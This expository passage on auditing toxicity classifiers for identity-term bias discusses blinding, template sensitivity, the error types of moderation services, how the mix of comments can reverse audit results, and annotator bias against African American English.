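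Garg and colleagues found a milder version of this conflict. Their blind classifier, which could not tell the listed identity terms apart, had no swap gap for them. On real comments, blinding reduced the average difference between terms in the share of harmless comments correctly passed from 0.084 to 0.039, but increased the average difference in the share of toxic comments caught from 0.082 to 0.114. A light version of logit pairing slightly reduced both differences and halved the swap gap, so the two kinds of fairness do not always conflict.

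Template results can also change when a template is reworded without changing its meaning. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* reports that, across four language tasks, the resulting changes in measured bias ranged from an 81 percent reduction to a 162 percent increase.

Real comments contain contexts and expressions that an auditor might not think to put in a template. For *Lost in Moderation*, two researchers read a sample of harmless texts that five commercial services had flagged and sorted the errors by type. Neutral sentences containing an identity term, which are the main target of a swap test, accounted for 6 to 27 percent of the errors, depending on the service. Dialect and reclaimed language together accounted for 1 to 17 percent. Other errors involved slurs, descriptive statements and replies to hate speech.

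*Lost in Moderation* points out that comparing groups' error rates on real comments assumes that the labels are right and that the comments about each group are equally hard to classify. Templates avoid differences in difficulty, but their fixed severity can also distort the comparison.

The mix of comments can reverse the result. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) found that a language model flagged real comments about Muslims 22.8 percentage points more often than those about Christians. This figure includes correct flags, so some of the gap may reflect more abuse of Muslims in the data. They then divided the comments among 20 simulated auditors. When each auditor's share differed greatly from the whole, many auditors found a gap in the opposite direction, although they were all testing the same model.

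Wrong labels are especially troublesome in tests of how a classifier treats authors. If annotators mistake harmless posts in African American English for abuse, a classifier that repeats the mistake will appear accurate, and its error rates will not show the bias. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in the dialect as toxic. Annotators who know the dialect should make fewer such mistakes, but the disagreement over reclaimed slurs suggests that even members of the same community may not agree on the correct label.
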